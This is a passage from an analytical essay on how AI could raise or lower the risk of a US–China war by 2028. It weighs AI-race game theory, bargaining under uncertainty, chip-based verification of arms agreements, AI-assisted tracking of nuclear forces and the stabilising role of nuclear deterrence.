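| Germany, 1914 | Railways and industry would allow a rapid defeat of France, then a war against Russia | Four years of war and defeat |
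| Germany against the Soviet Union, 1941 | The methods that had beaten France would work again | Troops went deep into Russia without winter coats |
| United States in Vietnam | Helicopters and bombing would defeat the Viet Cong | They did not |
| United States in Iraq, 2003 | Precision weapons would make the war easy | The government fell fast, but the war went on |
| Russia in Ukraine, 2022 | The invasion would go almost as smoothly as the seizure of Crimea in 2014 | A long war |

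It adds the example of the air power theorists Giulio Douhet and Billy Mitchell, who expected bombing to frighten whole populations into rapid surrender. Neither Germany's bombing of Britain nor the Allied bombing of Germany had that effect. AI could encourage similar hopes because it speeds up war and attacks on command systems. An attacker might believe it could knock out the enemy's leadership at the start.

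A leader who makes this mistake overestimates the odds of winning and underestimates the cost of the war. Underestimating the cost can be enough to cause a war, as in the earlier example of a declining state, where a lower cost alone turned peace into war.

However, the examples are all wars that took place, and most went badly for the side that had expected a quick win. To test whether new technology makes leaders reckless, we would also need to count the times they had a promising new weapon and did not attack. It is also in doubt whether the technology caused these wars. In 2022, an earlier success seems to have misled Putin more than a new weapon did. Some attackers do win quickly, as Brookings accepts and as Germany did against France in 1940. Only the two German cases involved great powers on both sides, and neither side had nuclear weapons.

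False hopes still seem a danger for an invasion of Taiwan, which Beijing might hope to complete before American forces could intervene. They matter less for a blockade, which applies pressure slowly.

### The race itself

Two governments may race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, even if both would prefer to go slowly. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use a simple model to show why. Two countries each choose between a careful pace and a fast one that neglects safety. The winner of the race receives A and the loser receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one goes fast, the careful country's chance falls below a half, to x. If either goes fast, both lose s because of the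 extra danger.

Going fast while the other country is careful therefore brings an extra expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain is larger than s, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by going fast whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both were careful. If the gain is smaller than s, neither country wants to speed up as long as it trusts the other to be careful.

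Suppose that winning is worth 100, losing is worth 20, and a careful country has a one-in-four chance of beating a fast one. The gain from going fast alone is then 0.25 × 80 = 20. The payoffs to one country are:

| Shared cost | Both careful | Only this country fast | Only the rival fast | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| 30 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 30 |

In the top row, going fast is always better. In the bottom row, it is better only if the rival does too, so distrust can start a race that neither side wants.

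Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which the countries choose repeatedly until one develops AGI. If the gain from going fast exceeds the shared cost, restraint becomes harder to sustain as the chance of reaching AGI in the next round rises, because the smaller benefits of cooperating along the way matter less. On these assumptions, the pressure to race would be strongest when AGI is close.

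Katzke and Futerman think the real situation resembles the bottom row. If superintelligence could overpower any army, then losing control of it, or provoking a war over it, would be a catastrophe. But the same assumption makes winning the race more valuable and losing it more frightening, so it doesn't settle which effect is larger. In one of their own examples, for instance, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If the United States considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build superintelligence.

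The RAND model explains why countries might race, but not why a race would end in war. In the model, neither country can attack the other, and instability between great powers is only one of the shared harms, along with misuse and loss of control. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, cite research that found a markedly higher probability of war when existing rivals had an arms race. The United States and China are rivals, but rivalry itself could cause both the arms race and the war.

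It is also unclear whether the United States and China are in an arms race. Kempkey and colleagues cite the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who argues that military spending on AI is growing far too slowly to count as one. Rendall and colleagues add that China doesn't obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States has allowed exports of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd in an all-out race.

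Even so, they worry that talk of an AI race could start one. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a crash programme to build AGI, and Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and they expect a race to increase the chance that a crisis over the island turns into war.

### Smaller wars

A great-power war could also grow out of a conflict between other parties. In 2024, 61 conflicts involving at least one state were active, the most in any year since records began in 1946. Kempkey and colleagues describe three ways such conflicts could make a great-power war more likely as AI advances.

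One path to great-power war starts when great powers back opposite sides in a conflict and are drawn into the fighting. A clash between Chinese and Philippine ships in the South China Sea could trigger America's defence treaty with the Philippines. AI makes it cheaper to help a proxy, and an autonomous weapon might hit a great power's forces by mistake.

The second is less direct. Local wars lead countries to change patrons, as several in the Sahel did when they turned from France to Russia. They also spread disinformation that makes it harder for great powers to trust each other in a crisis, and AI-generated video and audio could make that disinformation worse.

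Third, armies test new weapons in small wars. In Ukraine, an AI system scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea share lessons from the war, and other armies are spending more on autonomous weapons as a result.

Kempkey and colleagues estimate the risk of direct escalation by multiplying four quantities: how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers join opposite sides, how often this creates pressure to escalate, and how often de-escalation fails. A long peace can be fragile because small changes in the last quantity matter so much. If leaders go from defusing 99 per cent of dangerous cases to defusing 98 per cent, the risk of war doubles, but almost nobody would notice the change beforehand.

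The Cold War is the best evidence against this part of the case, which assumes that AI will create pressure faster than leaders can relieve it. The Cold War included dozens of proxy wars, and none led to a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Great powers often use proxies to avoid fighting each other. Kempkey and colleagues reply that the Cold War was dangerous and that leaders managed it well, though sometimes only barely. Those leaders had hours to make decisions and decades of practice in talking to each other, and AI could take away some of that time. But AI might also improve early warning and crisis management.

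The Cold War record is less reassuring for the United States and China. Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea after a civil conflict drew both countries in. Kempkey and colleagues don't count this as a great-power war, which is defensible because China was weak in 1950. A similar clash today would certainly be one.

They estimate the probability that a risk goes up, but not by how much. They say that the increase from proxy wars may be small, and that the increase from weapons testing and arms races is "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest". This caution seems fair. Their analysis gives a forecaster some reason to raise the probability of a US–China war slightly, but very little reason to change the probability that China will decide to invade Taiwan.

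## The case that AI makes great-power war less likely

Many of the dangers described so far come from a period when AI improves quickly and nobody can tell how strong a rival's AI has become. Some writers accept this and conclude that the period should be as short as possible. Others expect AI to help governments judge each other's strength and check each other's promises.

### Racing through the uncertain years

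The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues for faster AI progress in "Racing Toward Clarity", an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She starts from the security dilemma, Robert Jervis's idea that a state can make its rivals feel less safe just by trying to protect itself. A government that can't tell whether a rival's new weapons are for defence or attack assumes the worst. It arms too, and may decide that striking soon is safer than waiting. Kreps blames this uncertainty for the repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962.

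She thinks AI makes the dilemma worse because it is hard to measure and because companies with their own timetables now lead much of the work. In her view, the danger is greatest before AGI arrives, in what she calls the "pre-AGI zone", and grows the longer this period lasts. Once AGI exists, she expects governments to use it mainly for forecasting, such as estimating how sanctions would hurt the country imposing them or how likely a proxy war is to escalate. Governments and companies would each keep their own systems but agree on common ways of testing them. Even if their forecasts only partly converged, each side would have a better idea of how the other would interpret its moves.

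Her argument holds if racing doesn't raise the yearly risk of war too much. Suppose, for illustration, that uncertainty about AI adds half a percentage point a year to that risk. The added risk comes to about 9.5 per cent over 20 years but only 2.5 per cent over five, so racing is safer if the yearly risk stays the same. If racing quadruples the added risk to 2 percentage points a year, the benefit disappears.

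There are good reasons to think that racing would raise the risk of war. A race would speed up the shift in power. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, adds that competition already leads companies to cut corners. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that let them relax their safeguards if others do. Companies sometimes used to hold back a finished model for many months, but Brundage says outside testers now typically get a few days to a few weeks to test one.

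Kreps also assumes that governments can follow each other's progress from published test results and the amount of computing power in use. Neither would have revealed the weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026. She admits that a state could lose by opening up while its rival stays secretive, and that China might prefer secrecy.

She also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, little of the uncertain period is left to shorten. That period may also have no clear end. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, raises the possibility that AGI will arrive gradually and that outsiders won't be able to observe it. Kreps makes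 a good case for openness but a weaker one for speed. On her own timetable, the years up to 2028 fall inside the dangerous period.

### Better information

AI can help governments judge their chances in a war even before it reaches human level. It can already go through satellite images and intercepted messages faster than human staff. If both sides judged their chances more accurately, there should be fewer wars that each side enters expecting to win. Kreps offers no data for this, but the argument follows from Fearon's account of why bargaining fails.

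It does require both sides to learn the truth. Suppose that in the $100 game, where fighting costs each player $20, player A would in fact win 75 per cent of the time.

| Who knows the true odds | A's estimate of its own chance | B's estimate of its own chance | Combined value of fighting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 70% | $80 | A deal is possible |
| Only A | 75% | 70% | $105 | No deal is possible |
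| Both | 75% | 25% | $60 | A deal is possible |

At first A is too pessimistic, which offsets B's overconfidence. When only A learns the truth, they want more than $100 between them, so no split can satisfy both. A could tell B what it learned, but B would suspect a bluff.

Something similar could happen over Taiwan. If Chinese commanders are as unsure that China could beat the United States as the authors von Sydow reviewed are, their doubts help keep the peace. A convincing simulation could remove those doubts, but it could also show that a landing would fail. No simulation can show how an American president will respond if the president hasn't decided.

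Governments could feel this effect by 2028, because it needs only existing AI and leaders who pay attention to it. But it isn't clear whether the effect would raise or lower the risk of great-power war.

### Promises that a rival can check

Arms agreements could benefit from the same analysis. If AI can search far more images and signals than human inspectors, a country that breaks an agreement is more likely to get caught early, while its rival can still respond without going to war. But a system good enough to count mobile missile launchers for a treaty may also be good enough to find them for an attack.

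Promises about AI are harder to check. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection as Kreps and Brundage, put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses are so similar that inspectors would have to look into a country's economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military and civilian AI visibly different, for example by using distinct hardware for military systems.

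A more ambitious idea is to build the check into the chips. With a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a separate processor would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant casing. It could prove to outsiders that the chip had followed an agreed rule without revealing what else the chip was doing. A stricter version could block work that broke the rule. Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss how rival states could come to trust such a device in *Part III* of a series on flexHEGs. China and the United States might each supply one of two processors, and the device would lock itself if the processors' outputs disagreed. Inspectors would also examine a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. At that rate, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 doctored devices but less than a 10 per cent chance of catching a batch of 100, and a single doctored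 device might be enough to steal a powerful model.

FlexHEGs could support two kinds of promise. A balance-of-power guarantee stops any country from getting too far ahead. States could cap the size of AI models or the computing power used to train them. They could also let each bloc disable much of the other's AI computing by withholding a licence. Neither side would expect to use this veto often, but it would give the side that is behind some leverage to demand a slowdown or a share of the technology. The weak point of caps is that researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power, and AI is already helping them.

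A sovereignty guarantee lets the leading state stay ahead but commits it not to threaten others. The leading state might promise not to develop anything that would undermine their nuclear deterrents, or to deploy only drones designed not to take part in an attack. Leading states would much prefer this kind of guarantee. Aarne and Petrie doubt that it would satisfy weaker states, because nobody can list in advance the inventions that might defeat a deterrent. By the time one appeared, the weaker states would have lost most of their bargaining power.

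Either guarantee could work without freezing the balance of power. In the earlier example, where the declining state's odds fell from 0.6 to 0.1, fighting was worth 1.1 and waiting only 1.0. A balance-of-power guarantee that kept tomorrow's odds at 0.2 would close the gap. So would a sovereignty guarantee that secured the declining state a tenth of tomorrow's prize whatever its odds. But both depend on the rival keeping its promise once it is strong. A device that only reports violations doesn't force it to, since a government can stop the reporting, or move some chips to a secret site and say it lost them.

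Aarne and Petrie call both kinds of guarantee radical and speculative. Neither is likely to affect the risk of war by 2028, because governments would have to agree on a design, manufacture it and deal with all the chips they already own. A cap on the total computing power in data centres could come sooner because it would need no new hardware, though it would need good tracking of chip sales.

### Richer countries with more to lose

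AI could also make countries much richer, which would give them more to lose in a war. Suppose a war would cost a country a tenth of what the disputed territory is worth to it. If its economy doubles, the war would still destroy the same share of it, and the territory is worth no more than before, the cost rises to a fifth. In the same example of a declining state, that increase alone would prevent the war. Growth might also make countries less tempted to seize oil, minerals or farmland, especially if AI helped find substitutes.

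This argument is less persuasive for Taiwan, because Beijing regards the island as part of the nation and growth can't substitute for it. Europe's great powers went to war in 1914 even though they were richer and more closely tied by trade than they had ever been.

Uneven growth could even make war more likely. If two economies start out equal and one grows by 20 per cent a year while the other grows by 5 per cent, the first is almost twice as large after five years. The slower country then faces the kind of relative decline that can lead to preventive war. CNAS gives some reason to expect a more gradual change, because a country with AGI would still have to find valuable uses for it that cost less than the alternatives.

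The prospect of growth doesn't guarantee cooperation either. In the basic model of RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the United States and China grow fastest if they cooperate, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. And even an economy growing at 20 per cent a year takes almost four years to double, so extra wealth can't do much to deter a war before 2028.

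### Dangers that both sides share

Rivals may cooperate if they fear something more than they fear each other. In *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (August 2025), Michael Chase and William Marcellino of RAND argue that the United States and China have reason to cooperate because neither can deal alone with rogue actors who use AGI to develop new weapons of mass destruction, or with autonomous AI agents that set off a crisis. Both countries also want to avoid a war that starts from a misunderstanding. Chase and Marcellino think cooperation will take "a deliberate and carefully calibrated diplomatic effort" (quoted in RAND's *Reducing AI Risks*, 2025).

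In the earlier model of the AI race, a large enough shared danger removed the reason to speed up, but only for a country that trusted its rival to be careful. RAND's report on that model concludes that the incentives will favour speed until the two countries base their coordination on common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each understands the danger and knows that the other does too.

The two governments took some steps towards this in 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May and that their officials held a first dialogue on it in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the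 US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit produced no formal AI agreement. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. At talks in Shenzhen that month, Xi called for AI to stay under human control and Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

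Unofficial contacts go back further. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese members of the dialogue ask whether their governments could work together against misuse of AI by such groups.

Rivals can cooperate on a shared danger, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they worked together to stop the spread of nuclear weapons while arming opposite sides in other countries' wars. An incident channel would be most useful during a blockade or a stand-off at sea, where a malfunctioning AI system might look like an attack. It would do little to stop an invasion that Beijing had already decided on. China might also suspend the channel during a crisis, as it suspended several military channels in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House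 of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Still, of the ways AI could make war less likely, this cooperation has the best chance of mattering by 2028, mainly by lowering the risk that a smaller clash becomes a US–China war.

### A lead too large to fight

If one country pulled far enough ahead, the other might never have a good moment to attack. The Metasophist's *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, a forum essay, considers a dominant state, the Hegemon, and a weaker Challenger. It assumes that AGI obeys its owner and improves itself so fast that nobody can catch up. If the Hegemon reaches AGI first, the Challenger is too weak to strike. If the Challenger is about to reach it first, the Hegemon could strike but would risk nuclear retaliation. The Metasophist therefore expects a fast take-off to make war less likely, though not necessarily to make the world better, since states with unchecked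 power have rarely treated others well. The case where the Hegemon is first agrees with the earlier example, in which the weaker state never attacks.

If AI progresses more slowly, neither side gains a decisive lead. The Metasophist cites the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who thought in 1958 that races for better weapons lead to war less often than races for more of them, because the next breakthrough can always change who is ahead. But if AI can hide inside a rival's networks, both sides may misjudge their strength, and neither can enforce an agreement to stay out of the other's networks.

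Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more political version of this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the technological lead of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, in which the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He wants the United States and its allies to build a lead of about two years and, once it is clear that they will win, offer China a deal. They would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the technology's spread. He expects China to agree because it would know it couldn't win.

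China would have to reach that conclusion before it decided to fight, and Aschenbrenner himself expects the incentives to strike first to be "tremendous" at the start. Each side would want to disable the other's computing clusters before either gained a permanent lead. To prevent that lead, a weaker country would only need to destroy enough data centres in time, not win a war, so the Metasophist's comparison of overall strength is too reassuring.

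To be deterred, China would also have to believe that the lead exists. Demonstrating it might give away the advantage, just as revealing that you have broken a code prompts the enemy to change it. The lead might not last either, since Aschenbrenner thought American laboratories were so poorly protected that China could steal their models. Even if China believed that the lead was real and would last, it would have to rely on an American promise of non-interference that nobody could enforce, which is an extreme case of the commitment problem.

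Aschenbrenner suggested that AGI might arrive in about 2027, and noted that China's armed forces were supposed to be ready to invade Taiwan the same year. Even on that schedule, the world in 2028 would probably be in the early stage of the race, when he thought an attack would be most tempting. A two-year lead in superintelligence would not yet be secure.

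## The case that nuclear weapons keep the risk much as it was

Aschenbrenner hoped that a two-year lead in superintelligence would let the United States set terms for China. James Fearon thinks nuclear weapons would prevent this. In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* (2025), an essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he expects AI to change armies and economies a good deal, but not to let a country with AGI take much territory from a nuclear-armed rival.

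### Why a weak nuclear state is hard to dominate

Nuclear weapons changed war more because a state can use them on an enemy's cities without first defeating its army than because they are so powerful. Fearon takes this point from the strategist Thomas Schelling and illustrates it with North Korea, which has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population. Before 1945, a determined great power could have overrun such a country unless another great power protected it. Today the United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, yet it can't safely invade and hasn't managed to stop Kim Jong Un from building his own. More wealth would hardly help, since the United States and South Korea together already have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

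Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country that is losing the conventional battle can still raise its bid, so the result depends heavily on which side cares more.

This argument applies much better to the American and Chinese homelands than to Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons. Fearon lists Taiwan with Berlin, Cuba and Kashmir as places over which nuclear powers might run such risks, and he accepts that AI could help a state seize territory it values for nationalist reasons. China could invade or blockade the island, and even fight the American navy, without either country trying to conquer the other. So his essay is mainly a reason to doubt that AI will add much to the risk of a US–China war, not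 a reason to think the risk was low to begin with.

A country could escape the auction only by destroying almost all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or by stopping almost all of those fired in reply. Fearon thinks the rival could prevent either, even with much worse AI, because only a few of its weapons need to get through. It could build decoys, move its launchers at random and cut its command networks off from the internet. If the attacker perfected missile defence, the rival could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities, much as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. A colleague suggested to Fearon that if AI ever made submarines easy to find in the oceans, China could keep missile submarines in Lake Qinghai and the United States could use Lake Superior.

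One can always answer a countermeasure by imagining a still cleverer AI. Fearon likens this to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He argues that if superintelligence could do anything physics allows, racing to build it would make little sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with it. He finds it more useful to ask what it couldn't do. It couldn't predict where an army will attack if the general decides by tossing a coin in private. It also couldn't predict whether the United States and China will be at war in 2028, because that depends on too many small events that nobody can observe. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would be the main worry then.

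Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be real even if it is hard to imagine. People who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a good reason not to treat Fearon's list of limits as complete. But even a superintelligence would need sensors and weapons to disarm a country, and we can say quite a lot about how many it would need and what they would have to do.

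### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Low-frequency sound travels a long way, but the ocean distorts it and shipping adds noise. Winter-Levy mentions that modern submarines are so quiet that some have collided with each other.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint clues that mean little separately, such as sonar readings, the disturbance a steel hull causes in the magnetic field, and the slight surface wake that a radar satellite might detect. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes a detailed case that this could work. Satellites with lasers might detect submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow them. Pimpale argues that AI matters mostly because it would make the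 engineering cheap enough for a country to afford huge numbers of satellites and drones.

A navy can respond by playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, jamming the sensors, or keeping its boats close to home, where its other forces can protect them. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that small underwater drones have little power and struggle to communicate, and that better AI alone won't solve either problem. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

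The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press note in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017) that the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea during parts of the Cold War. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Chinese submarines also have to pass through known narrow waters to reach the open ocean. But an attacker has to find every submarine and sink them all at about the same time, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

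### Tracking mobile launchers

Russia and China also put nuclear missiles on large trucks. The crews can hide under bridges or in tunnels and move at night or under cloud. American forces had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991, but satellites have improved much since then. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) compare a French satellite of the late 1980s, which cost $200 million and showed details 10 metres across, with a commercial one that costs less than $5 million and shows details half a metre across. The company that runs the newer satellites plans to photograph a given place up to 30 times a day.

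That is one picture every 48 minutes on average. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can cover 32 kilometres in that time. Radar satellites could fill some of the gaps because they work through cloud and darkness. AI can search the images far faster than human analysts, and it can be trained on the many photographs of launchers on parade in Beijing. This narrows down where each launcher could be, so an attacker has a smaller area to bombard. But the attacker still has to send the location to a missile, and the truck can drive on while the missile is in the air. The defender can also put netting over roads, build dummy trucks or, in a crisis, shoot at the satellites.

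Suppose that an attacker nevertheless has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, and that the result for one launcher doesn't affect the others. The chance of destroying all 50 launchers in a small force is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8 per cent. On average, 2.5 launchers survive.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 50 | Average survivors of 50 | Chance of destroying all 200 | Average survivors of 200 |
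|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 2.5 | Less than 0.01% | 10 |
| 99% | 61% | 0.5 | 13% | 2 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 0.05 | 82% | 0.2 |

To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 50, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.8 per cent against each.

If the misses come from faulty warheads, firing two at each launcher would raise the success rate per launcher from 95 to 99.75 per cent, and the chance of destroying all 50 from 8 to 88 per cent. A second warhead doesn't help if the launcher is somewhere else. Missile silos are now so exposed because they can't move. Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 per cent chance today.

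The calculation also assumes that each launcher's chance of survival is independent of the others'. If the attacker finds every launcher with the same AI system, one trick could fool it everywhere. If that system works perfectly 95 per cent of the time and fails completely otherwise, the average number of survivors is still 2.5, but the attacker now has a 95 per cent chance of total success and a 5 per cent chance of facing all 50 launchers. A leader would find that gamble more tempting, but would have no way to check the 95 per cent figure before attacking.

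The problem is much easier in peacetime, because Russia and China keep most of their launchers in known garrisons. In a longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale therefore considers an attack without warning the most feasible kind, though it is also the kind a leader has least reason to order. If fighting over Taiwan had begun or looked likely, China would have good reason to send its launchers out of their garrisons.

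### Shooting down the survivors

A missile shield has to detect the launches, track possibly hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound and hit the real warheads, in less than half an hour. The United States has 44 interceptors for this purpose, and Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If the Americans fired four at each warhead, they could engage only 11 warheads. They would have about a 96 per cent chance of stopping each one and about a 63 per cent chance of stopping all 11.

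AI could predict missiles' paths, help tell warheads from decoys and perhaps design cheaper interceptors. But the defender sees only the decoys that its enemy chooses to show in tests, and the enemy may use those tests to mislead the AI. Adding decoys is also usually cheaper than adding interceptors. According to Winter-Levy, a shield that might stop North Korea's missiles, though not Russia's, would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

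Pimpale thinks AI could reverse this economic disadvantage. In one illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, until AI cuts the interceptor's cost a hundredfold, to $100,000. But Pimpale's article forecasts only a tenfold fall in the cost of military hardware by the mid-2030s, which would leave the interceptor costing as much as the missile. Even a tenfold fall looks ambitious. Research and administration take up between about half and 70 per cent of spending at the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, so if AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest would have to come from cheaper parts and production, which Pimpale expects because design and testing make up much of the price of space components.

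The better argument for taking missile defence seriously is that it can be combined with a first strike. If the strike destroys each of 50 launchers with a probability of 95 per cent, and a shield stops 90 per cent of the missiles that the survivors fire, each launcher has only a 0.5 per cent chance of getting a single-warhead missile through. The chance that nothing gets through rises from 8 per cent without the shield to 78 per cent with it. The attacker would still have more than a one-in-five chance of losing at least one city, before counting any submarines.

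### Attacking nuclear command

An attacker could also try to stop the order to retaliate from reaching the weapons. The American system for giving such orders has more than 150 parts, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Press argues in *NC3 and Crisis Instability* that accurate weapons and better sensors have made systems like this easier to destroy. Some parts, such as bunkers 700 metres underground, remain very hard to reach.

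Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to make a difference here, and also the hardest to assess. AI might find software flaws that let an attacker blind the warning system or delay an order. But the attacker would need to stay inside the network undetected for a long time, and couldn't test its software on the real target without seeming to start a war. A delay would only give the attacker time to hit the other side's weapons, and some countries have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to retaliate if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country.

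Fearon suggests protecting orders with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 make the encryption look less dependable than it did when he wrote. The printed codes are safer, because no advance in mathematics can break them if they are truly random, secret and used only once.

### How a partial success could still be dangerous

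A first strike that destroyed 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would still leave enough to devastate the United States, so most academic specialists think improving a first strike to that level means little. American policy has long been based on a different view, called damage limitation, which is that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that it is worth being able to reduce the damage even if nobody can prevent it.

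The difference matters most in a crisis. If an attacker can destroy 95 per cent of 50 launchers and each surviving launcher lands one warhead, striking first means that 2.5 warheads hit the attacker's country on average. In calm times, waiting means none do, so striking would make no sense. But if the attacker's leaders think there is a 10 per cent chance that the enemy is about to fire all 50, waiting means five warheads on average, twice as many as striking. The two options are equal when that chance is 5 per cent. If a first strike could destroy only half the launchers, the threshold would be 50 per cent. This calculation counts only warheads landing at home. It leaves out deaths in the other country and the possibility that the enemy fires while the attack is under way. Still, it shows how better tracking could make a crisis more dangerous without making a first strike safe.

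Fearon sees this danger too. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, and worries more about two governments in a crisis that each fear the other will strike. The fear needn't be justified. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than what it can actually do. A government that fears for its weapons might hand launch authority to lower-ranking officers or drive its launchers faster, and either would increase the risk of an accident. A government might also miss a real change. Everyone would notice thousands of new interceptors, but an American breakthrough in analysing images its satellites already collect could stay secret.

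China has more reason to worry than Russia. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* puts China's arsenal at roughly 600 warheads, while Russia has several thousand. Lieber and Press concluded in 2017 that improved sensors and accuracy were widening the gap between strong nuclear powers and weak ones. China is trying to close that gap. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (2023), Lieber and Press expected China's deliverable warheads to double from about 350 to 700 within a few years, and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. As the table shows, a larger force protects well against imperfect tracking, so China's weapons could become safer even as American AI improves. China's small arsenal also makes it a poor candidate to attempt a first strike itself, because it couldn't spare the warheads to bombard large areas of ocean.

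Horowitz expects that the states most confident in their ability to retaliate will take the fewest risks with AI in their nuclear forces. If that is right, US actions that make China doubt its deterrent could lead it to automate more of its nuclear system than it otherwise would.

### Slow armies and ordinary politics

A broader argument that AI will change little rests on the sceptics' point that inventions are slow to change an army, and doesn't depend on nuclear weapons. The American inventor Robert Fulton offered Britain a submarine about a century before German submarines became a serious weapon in the First World War. Fearon expects a similar delay with AI, because thousands of people with different interests have to agree on how to use it. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise argues that the military advantage of getting AGI first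 is easy to overstate.

Armed forces are especially cautious with nuclear weapons because they want the weapons to work when ordered and never otherwise. A 2026 interview in War on the Rocks describes AI in nuclear operations as "clearly taking a back seat" to other concerns at the Pentagon. Engineers would also have to train an AI missile-warning system on simulated attacks, because there have been hardly any real ones. But Horowitz doesn't expect caution to last in every case. He thinks people tend to trust a new technology too much at first and too little later, after it has improved. That first period could be dangerous if leaders trusted an AI system that appeared to have found every Chinese launcher.

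An intelligence agency could start using AI to sort satellite images within months, but acting on the results would take much longer, because it requires weapons, rehearsals and a president willing to risk the results being wrong. Even Pimpale, who thinks AI could eventually defeat nuclear deterrence, sets the scenario in the mid-2030s and estimates that a country with a sufficient lead would still need two to five years to build what it needed. The first satellite of the American radar network that Pimpale describes is not due to launch until 2028.

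Political limits could outlast the technical ones. The United States held back from attacking the Soviet Union while it alone had atomic bombs, partly because its leaders thought the public would not accept it. Overwhelming technical superiority also did not win it the war in Afghanistan. China's leaders will still have to decide how much they want Taiwan, whether their forces can take it and what America would do, and by 2028 AI may have changed those judgements only slightly. But slow adoption would also delay the ways AI might keep the peace, since an army that is slow to trust AI with a first strike may be just as slow to trust it to recognise a false alarm.

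## Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI programme?

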